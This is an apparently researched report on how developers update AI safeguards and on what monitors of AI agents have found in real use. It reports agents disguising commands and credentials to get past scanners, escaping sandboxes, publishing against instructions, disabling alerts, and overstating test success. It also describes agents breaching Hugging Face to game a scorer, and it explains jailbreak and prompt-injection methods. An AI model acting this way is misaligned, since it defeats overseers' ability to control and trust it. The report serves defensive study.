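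The new version can then run in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without affecting it. If its alarms look reasonable, the company turns on blocking for a small share of users and then extends it to more, as it would with a new version of the agent.

The company should also store each classifier with the threshold and rules that engineers tested alongside it, so that it can quickly restore a combination that worked if an update causes problems. Restoring the old classifier reopens the gap that prompted the update, so the company should keep the block on the original package separate from the classifier and leave it in place.

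### The exposure window

The attack can keep succeeding while the engineers work. The expected number of successes is

successes = attempts per day × success rate × days until the update

If attackers make 200 attempts a day and 10% succeed, updating safeguards every five days allows 200 × 0.10 × 5 = 100 successes between updates. Updating them every 12 hours allows 200 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 10.

This assumes that attempts arrive at a steady rate and that the update stops the attack completely. If word of the attack spreads and attempts double each day, starting from 200 on the first day, the five-day cycle allows 620 successes, while the 12-hour cycle still allows about 10.

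Faster engineering helps less when nobody notices the attack at first. If detection takes three days, a five-day update leaves the company exposed for 8 days, and the attack succeeds 160 times. A half-day update reduces the exposure to 3.5 days and the successes to 70. Making the update ten times as fast therefore cuts successes by only a little over half.

A gradual release also leaves some users unprotected for longer. If protection expands evenly from no users to all users over two days, about 20 more attacks succeed than with an immediate release. The chance to catch a faulty update early may justify the delay. But when each successful attack steals keys, the company may prefer to release a narrow rule to everyone at once and only the classifier gradually.

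### Training data from written rules

Developers can prepare for some attacks before they happen. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks that seek information about weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues generated the classifiers' training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

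A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and another model filters out accidental refusals. Software then creates more examples by paraphrasing and translating these and adding known jailbreak styles. A model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of known ones. The researchers add a large pool of harmless conversations and train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier updates its score after every token, so it can cut off an answer partway through.

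Developers update this safeguard by editing the rules and generating new data, so they don't have to wait for real attacks. Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this flexibility by writing a second constitution, focused on chemical weapons.

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a model protected by a prototype safeguard to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype was impractical because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

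A later version of the safeguard increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked over 95% of artificial jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from its training data, while the model alone blocked 14%. However, the participants had attacked the earlier prototype, not this version, so the strongest evidence of robustness and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Anthropic has since reported that people paid to find flaws through a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most of the harmful questions in a subject.

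One apparent universal jailbreak reported to Sharma and colleagues came from an error in the deployment software, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Engineers therefore need to test updates in the complete system, because other software can still let text through after a classifier correctly flags it.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that evaded the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its request. It can recognise harmful answers that would look harmless on their own, but it used 50% more compute. The researchers reduced this by adding a first stage that needs little compute, and reduced it further by using an activation probe as that stage.

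In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%). Averaging helps because the probe and the larger classifier make less similar errors than two ordinary classifiers do.

The table compares four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

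| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

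The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the previous generation. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in shadow mode for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that figure came from a different system and different traffic. Compared with the rebuilt previous generation, the drop is about 32%. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

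The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments to testers partway through the series, so the comparison is less exact.

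No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Testers in the bounty programme had not found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a jailbreak therefore depends partly on who does it. These results all concern answers about weapons. Developers could also use written rules to generate training data about tool calls, but the error rates might be very different.

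### Rapid response to a few examples

Some attacks will get past any classifier, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a defence can adapt after developers have seen only a few of them. The study used six types of jailbreak and three target models. For each type, the defence received one or a few successful examples, and a language model wrote 1,000 variants that applied the same approach to other harmful requests. The researchers used these variants and harmless prompts to build five kinds of defence. They then tested each defence on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions it had not seen.

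The best defence was a retrained input classifier. Given one example of each attack type, it reduced successful attacks by a factor of more than 240 on the observed types and more than 15 on altered versions. Much of this reduction came from training on variants of those examples. Across both test sets, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants per type.

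Automatically written text patterns also cut successful attacks of the observed types by a factor of more than 15 after one example, but they did much worse than the classifier on altered versions. A company could still use them temporarily while it retrains the classifier.

Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly with the retrained classifier. That result may be optimistic, because the harmless training prompts and the test prompts came from the same public collection, WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit probably came from fitting the classifier to WildChat.

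The benchmark also supplies the defence's first examples of an attack, whereas in deployment somebody has to notice a successful attack before the response can begin. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious damage. Rapid response is poorly suited to an agent that can leak all of a company's keys in one action, because the first observed attack may already have leaked them.

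### From a benchmark to a working product

Later systems automate more of the cycle. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that, without human review, collects jailbreaks from published datasets, searches for new research papers, and summarises each paper as an entry in its database of attack strategies. Such a system can prepare for an attack before it appears in the company's traffic, but could still be unprepared for an attack that hasn't been published.

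*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an update system for a commercial guardrail, a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor Technologies, which sells the guardrail, so the results are self-reported. The update system handles failures caused by new ways of disguising familiar harmful requests and by harmful subjects that are new to the guardrail.

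Staff collect examples of new disguises from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. New subjects are harder to find because the requests can look ordinary, so software also searches live traffic for conversations that are far from anything in the training data. It turns each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x) that represents its meaning, finds the ten closest training examples, and calculates

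novelty(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

where x′ stands for each of the ten examples and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The software keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's own scores. About 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations that resemble the training data would also pass this threshold, so the software groups similar conversations and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30.

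This limits the number of false leads but delays the response to rare threats. If a new kind of request appears 200 times a day and every instance passes the threshold, the group reaches 30 in under four hours. At five a day, it takes six days.

Once staff confirm a threat, three language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Using several models adds variety and helps when one refuses to write an example. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless examples also cover gambling, including advice against it, so the guardrail can't pass by blocking every mention of it. A separate agent checks the labels and looks for gaps in the batch. The system then tests the current guardrail on the new examples. If the guardrail mostly misses attacks, or mostly blocks harmless requests, the system adjusts the training data to correct this. After retraining,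 the system diagnoses any remaining weakness and either generates more data, trains further or releases the new version.

Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. An update starts only after staff confirm the threat, so these figures probably exclude the time before anyone noticed it. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Sangfor's team had previously handled three or four a month.

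On six new threats, the updated guardrail did better than fixed guardrails up to five times its size. The fixed guardrails had presumably never trained on those threats, so the comparison is good evidence that updating helps, but weaker evidence that this way of updating is better than others.

### Searching for attacks automatically

Developers can also look for new attacks themselves instead of waiting to observe them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming of the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker, rewarding it when it made the browser agent complete a harmful task. These tasks could take tens or hundreds of steps.

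OpenAI's automated attacker can test an attack in a simulator, which returns the agent's simulated reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before committing to it. This gives it an advantage over outsiders, because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the attack caused the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead.

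OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attack traces to improve its monitors and the safety instructions it gives the agent. OpenAI's account does not include success rates from before and after the update or the time the update took.

Google DeepMind has published more detailed results for its Gemini models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, built training data in three steps:

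1. They created conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email while it had access to simulated private information.
2. They used automated attack programs to add hidden instructions that caused the model to leak the information.
3. They generated correct responses, in which the model ignored the hidden instructions and completed the user's task, and filtered out responses that still obeyed the attacker.

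They used this data, together with reinforcement learning, to train Gemini 2.5. They then tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 did much worse when the researchers let three attack programs adapt to it. The most successful program still got it to leak a passport number in 53.6% of tests with an email tool, down from 99.8%, and in 94.6% of tests with a calendar tool, down from 100%. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

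Defences that pass fixed tests often do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Fixed tests are still useful, because in 8 of 24 comparisons, attacks developed without the defence in place worked better against it than attacks adapted to it. A company that ran only adaptive tests would have underestimated its risk in those cases.

Shi and colleagues report that attack success fell by an average of about 47%. This appears to mean percentage points, since their detailed results show the average across three programs and two tools falling from about 89% to 42%. The average overstates the protection, because a real attacker can choose whichever program works best.

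Adding a simple warning helped more than training alone. Shi and colleagues placed the warning after untrusted content, telling the model not to reveal private information. With the warning in place, the best attack on the calendar tool succeeded in 6.2% of tests on Gemini 2.5, and an attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded in 10.8%, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning. But the warning could also stop the agent from sharing private information with people the user trusts, even when the user asks it to, and the researchers expect it to work less well against more complicated attacks.

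Researchers have found that more capable models are sometimes easier to attack because they follow instructions better, including hostile ones. A defence that worked with an old model therefore needs new tests when the model changes.

### How an update can cause new problems

A classifier updated on known attacks may learn the phrases in its examples instead of what makes them harmful, and then miss the next version of the attack. Testing on altered versions helps, but the test cases need to differ from the training data in ways that matter. Shi and colleagues kept some tools out of training but used the same attack programs for training and testing, so their results are better evidence about new tools than about new kinds of attack.

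Retraining can also make a classifier worse at catching older attacks, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a guardrail that repeatedly learns from unfamiliar prompts and found that performance on familiar prompts varied by only about 0.4 percentage points during the updates. However, average performance can stay stable even when performance on one type of attack drops sharply. If an old type of attack makes up 2% of the attacks in a test set and recall on it falls from 90% to 70%, overall recall falls by only 0.4 points. Engineers should therefore keep examples of each old attack in the training data and report recall separately for each type.

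False alarm rates can rise gradually in a similar way. Suppose a company releases 15 updates and each raises the false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points. Each increase looks minor, but together they add 0.75 points, or 750 more false alarms per 100,000 harmless runs. Engineers would miss this if they compared each update only with the previous version, so they should also compare it with a fixed earlier baseline.

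An average refusal rate can also hide problems in particular subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals of harmless chemistry questions more noticeably than refusals of ordinary traffic. Similarly, a classifier that learns to spot attacks in package documentation could have little effect on most users but make an agent nearly useless to people who write security software. The best way to test for this is with harmless examples from the affected subject.

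Attackers may also try to pollute the data that a company uses for updates. *Rapid Poison* (2026) calculates that if a rapid-response system turns each observed attack into about three training examples, 18 polluted cases could make up 1% of its training data. Generating variants lets a defence learn from a few cases, but it also multiplies any polluted case that gets through.

Companies can limit this risk by recording where each case came from, capping how many come from one source, and having a person review cases before the system generates variants of them. They should also keep a trusted test set that no automatic process can change. If they discover bad data later, restoring an old classifier is only a temporary fix, because the data will affect the next version too. Engineers can use the source records to remove the bad data and retrain.

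Training data can also be polluted by accident. If a monitor's precision is 50% and the company automatically labels every alarm an attack, half of the new "attacks" in its training data will be harmless. The retrained monitor may then raise more false alarms of the same kind, adding more bad data. Having staff confirm each threat, as Sangfor requires, is therefore a sensible use of two hours, even though it slows the update.

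### Fast updates and reduced harm

A fast update can prevent fewer successful attacks than a slower but more effective one. Over 30 days, the attack with 200 attempts a day and a 10% success rate would succeed about 133 times if an update took five days and then cut the success rate by a factor of 15. It would succeed 305 times if the update took only 12 hours but halved the success rate.

Some published results measure only how quickly a developer fixes a flaw. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI systems, found a way to take control of ChatGPT Agent that worked about half of the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. That is fast, but it does not show how many real attacks the fix prevented or how easily an attacker could find another route.

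Two other studies measured how much updating a safeguard helps, but not how quickly it can be done. Peng and colleagues found large reductions in successful attacks on a benchmark that supplied the first examples of each attack immediately. Shi and colleagues used a more demanding test, with attacks that adapted, but the improvement came with a new generation of the model. Ming and colleagues measured both the update time and the improvement in detection, though they measured detection on test sets they had built themselves.

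None of these results measures how much harm the updates prevented in real use. A company could estimate this with a randomised limited rollout, like the one for new versions of an agent, by comparing successful attacks on accounts with the old and new defences. The comparison could overstate the update's benefit if attackers who fail against the new defences then target accounts with the old ones.

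The company also has to count every kind of attack. Suppose the update reduces one kind from 20 successes a day to 2, but attackers switch to another kind that succeeds 12 times a day. Total successes have fallen by only 6 a day, from 20 to 14. If the company counts only the attacks its updated classifier flags, it may miss the new ones and report a drop of 18. Incident reports, network logs and kernel records can reveal some of the missed attacks because they don't depend on the classifier.

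## What have monitors found in real use?

Most public evidence about monitors in real use comes from AI developers that monitor the agents their own employees use. OpenAI published the largest such account, about its internal coding agents, in March 2026. These agents are a sensitive case because they can reach some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards and sometimes try to change it.

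### OpenAI's internal coding monitor

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews sessions after they end. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the model receives the full conversation, including the chain of thought, the tool calls and their results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and gives each suspicious case a category and a severity. Employees who review alerts read only the conversations that look problematic.

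All of these figures come from OpenAI. The monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

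If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one trajectory in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. That is roughly seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read properly. The 0.1% that monitoring didn't cover would be up to 20,000 trajectories. These may not have been typical, because an agent in an unusual setup may also have unusual permissions.

OpenAI aims to review each session and pass the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes of the session's end. If an agent uploads a file in the first minute of a five-hour session, the alert could therefore arrive nearly five and a half hours later.

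*How we monitor internal coding agents*, a forum post by an OpenAI employee who worked on the monitor, reports that, among other things, agents disguised commands to get past monitors, used other copies of the model to get around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet and wrote prompt injections aimed at users. Tarre describes a case in which an agent received an access error and tried several ways around the restriction, hiding what it was doing, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

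It is sometimes unclear whether to count such a finding as a malfunction or an attack. In one case, an automated process had apparently asked a model for the time hundreds of times, and the model began to write messages telling the other party to delete a folder of access keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. A commenter on the forum thought the model was trying to make the questions stop. The post's author replied that the messages were unlikely to do that and looked more like text repeated from training data about prompt injection.

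### Employee reports as a test

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported internally, and others that people would probably have missed. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents* objected that employee reports are a weak test, and asked how OpenAI checks the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The author replied that the model would have to come up with such an attack itself, and expected monitors to detect a model planning one because current models' reasoning seemed easy to monitor and hard for the models to control. The author also said that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was now a high priority.

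The objection is a good one because employees report what they notice, such as a missing file, and a monitor that reads the whole record should catch those cases easily. The number of reports also matters, and Tarre does not give it. Flagging 10 out of 10 is compatible with missing 26% of similar cases, while flagging 300 out of 300 is compatible with missing only 1%. The reply works for a model that plans in its chain of thought, but it is less reassuring for GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI considers harder to monitor.

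OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but the company considers that test easier than real use in several respects. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity, though it may have missed such cases. By the 3/n rule, 20 million trajectories without such an alert would put the rate of the highest-severity cases that the monitor can detect below about one in 7 million.

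Another commenter asked whether a scheming model would report a copy of itself. The author agreed that this was a concern and said that OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, over every trajectory.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. They found several weaknesses, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed. They also found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Coverage in those months may therefore have been closer to 90% than to the 99.9% OpenAI had announced in March.

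OpenAI has since expanded the system. In September it caught a model that, because of a configuration error, had reached the live internet during a training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. That is much better than a review after the session ends, but it happened in training rather than real use. Diario TI reports that, as of late October, OpenAI had switched off alerts to human responders for its internal coding traffic, though the monitors still covered it.

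### A long-running model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees access to a model trained to work on its own for very long periods, the same model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. When the model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

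In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on a public site. The model followed the contest's instructions, and after about an hour it found a weakness in its sandbox and published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it.

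In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did so to keep the scanner from recognising it. These statements would have been plain evidence of intent to a monitor that read the trajectory, but the scanner checked only what passed through it at one moment.

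OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it:

- It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model further, partly because the model had become worse at remembering its instructions during long runs.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. If the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
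- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had stepped in.

Unlike the March monitor, the new monitor can act in time to prevent harm. But it lets the user decide whether to continue, and the user wants the task finished and may be tired of interruptions. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it published no detection rates. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because of chance and partly because the recreated environments were imperfect.

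Even a high detection rate on this replay would have been weak evidence about new failures, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these. The severity grades also call for some caution, because actions that may be minor on a research machine could be serious on a live service. In one missed case, the model ran a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model connected for no good reason to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach those of other employees.

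OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The company had retrained the model and changed its monitoring at the same time, so this result does not show how much the monitor contributed. The strongest evidence in the account is that the earlier tests missed behaviour that appeared during limited use by the company's own staff.

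### Misunderstandings and bad advice

Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that a monitor had analysed about a million coding tasks, and that Google DeepMind found most of its flags reflected misinterpretation or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. OpenAI's forum post similarly described the main problem as an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to. This agreement helps in deciding what to fix, but it doesn't establish how rare hostile intent is, because an agent that hides its intentions well is less likely to be flagged.

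An agent can also disable monitoring because it misunderstands an instruction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it turned off security alerts.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a data exposure at Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted bad advice in reply without permission. When an employee followed it, large amounts of data became visible for over two hours to engineers who had no right to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and rated it "Sev 1", its second-highest level.

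A monitor that checked only the agent's tool calls would have had a single forum post to assess. It could have flagged the post as unauthorised, but predicting the leak would have required recognising that the advice was wrong and that someone would follow it. An employee took the action that exposed the data, so that action would probably not appear in the agent's trace. Monitoring access to the data would have been a more direct way to detect the leak.

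The incident also shows how much a label can depend on who describes the event. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public incident database with an AI-generated summary, attributes the exposure to a "rogue" agent. ITPro's headline emphasizes the engineer's trust in the agent. One database could therefore count the event as a rogue agent and another as a human error.

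### METR's collection of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). The agent did both in 25 cases. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

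In none of the 44 cases did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if companies had applied it. This is encouraging, but cases in which an agent successfully erased the evidence are the least likely to enter the collection, because they would leave little for anyone to report. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or disclose. By October 2026, METR was warning that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

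The cases came from several places:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models | 21 |
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Nearly half of the collection therefore comes from Anthropic's publications. A company that published nothing would contribute no public cases, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents cause half of all incidents. The 18 cases from METR's tests are also a selection. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and included the ones it considered most interesting after a quick review.

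METR started the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to internal models and to private information about their monitoring, but they could redact material, and any of them could have withdrawn without a public announcement. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study found that monitors had caught many harmful actions, but that their quality varied and that someone who set out to disable or fool them could succeed.

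### Why the alert rates cannot be ranked

Another study illustrates how widely published rates can differ. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and their own work. They looked for agents that overstated their success, for example by deleting a failing test and saying the tests had been converted, and for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission.

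| Account | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding monitor | Moderate alerts, including those from deliberate tests | Tens of millions of trajectories | About 1,000 |
| Google DeepMind's prototype | Flagged events | About 1 million tasks | Mostly misinterpretation or overeagerness |
| Snowflake's detector | Flagged trajectories | About 18,000 a day | Under 0.2% |
| Transluce's study | Public sessions with severe misbehaviour | Sessions in the public dataset | 1.9% weakened monitoring, 1.8% oversold success |
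| METR's collection | Incidents described in enough detail to grade | No known total | 44 |
| Meta's data exposure | A confirmed security incident | No known total | 1 |

Transluce's rate of 1.9% is about 380 times OpenAI's rate of one moderate alert in 20,000 trajectories. Much of that gap could come from different definitions. Transluce counts cases where an agent merges code without authorisation or falsely claims that a reviewer approved it. OpenAI's monitor may rate the same behaviour below moderate severity or not flag it. Sessions and trajectories may also differ in length, and an agent has more chances to do something wrong in a longer run.

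Even with identical definitions, the number of alerts depends on the monitor as well as the agents. Suppose three companies each complete 1,000,000 runs:

| Company | Unsafe runs | Recall | False positive rate | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 0.01% | About 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 10% | 0% | 100 |
| C | 100 | 90% | 0.1% | About 1,090 |

Company C has the most alerts but the fewest unsafe runs. Company B has the fewest alerts because its monitor misses 900 of 1,000 unsafe runs. Correcting the alert counts for these errors, as one would correct an LLM judge's results, would require knowing each monitor's recall on real traffic, which OpenAI says it cannot yet measure with confidence.

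Companies also examine different shares of their traffic. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of part of its internal traffic, so nearly all incidents in that part would go unreviewed. Incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part. A company that reviewed all its traffic would report more incidents even if its agents behaved no worse.

OpenAI notes that its internal findings reflect its researchers' workflows and may not apply elsewhere. It also notes that safeguards that block actions hide what the models would otherwise have done. A company with strict sandboxes may therefore record few completed uploads and many blocked attempts, and its alert rate will depend on whether it counts those attempts.

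OpenAI recently studied models that often reason about what a test is measuring. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, though one might expect them to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models that scored better on the test tended to behave better in production, so the test was still useful for ranking them even though its absolute rates differed from those in production.

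OpenAI's replays make models easier to compare, because each model continues the same conversations. Comparing monitors would similarly require running each company's monitor on the same trajectories, including some known to be unsafe. Companies would also have to report alerts from deliberate tests separately, because readers can't tell from OpenAI's figure of about 1,000 how many alerts came from real work.

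## Why did monitoring fail to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. For these internal tests, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests and the auto-review system that checks risky actions. The intrusion is therefore evidence about how OpenAI monitored its research systems, but only weak evidence about how it monitors its customer products.

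Most of the public timeline comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they installed software through a shared package service, which they turned into a message board and a route to the internet. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those they discussed on the board.

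An inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could make their answers look legitimate.

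### Eight weeks of signals

Monitoring can fail at five stages. The monitor may never receive the records (visibility) or may not raise an alarm (detection). People may misjudge an alarm (interpretation), fail to tell anyone with the authority to act (escalation), or act too late or too narrowly (response).

| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | What OpenAI did | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
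| Late May | Staff saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | No response on record | Escalation |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Traced it to the evaluation and let the run continue | Interpretation |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of the package service | Rebuilt the service and closed the known routes | Escalation and response |
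| 7 July | No new signal | Resumed the cyber evaluations | Response |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, then broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Nothing | Visibility and detection |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping runs five and a half hours later | Response |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Identified its own agents as the likely intruders and contained them | None, but a week late |

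The agents posted their first request for help on the board on 12 May, during training. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the package service, and one team at OpenAI noticed around that time. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew about the escape in May, but it is more accurate to say that one team knew.

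The delay also affected the research model that drove most of the intrusion, which trained while the board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later found that this model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs. A faster response in May could have closed the route and removed some of those rewards.

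The monitoring worked on 27 June, when the security tool raised an alert and responders correctly traced the activity to agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not say why. They may have thought the alert was normal because a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking. But the agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before, which was not part of their task.

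A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the service. This time responders found that the agents had taken it over. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it without the flaws they had identified. But the agents still shared a service and still had tasks they could not solve. Responders had identified the message board in June, but the leaders handling the incident in July did not know how important it was. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

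OpenAI then had about three days to stop the agents before they first extracted private data from Hugging Face, early on 11 July. It reports no alert from that period. Its chain-of-thought monitors had focused on internal coding, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company did not monitor every training or inference workload that used tools. Wijk and colleagues later received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, so the records existed, but they did not reach a reasoning monitor while the agents were working. The visibility failure was therefore a gap in traffic coverage. The security tool that had flagged activity in June also raised no alert, which was a failure of detection.

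By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

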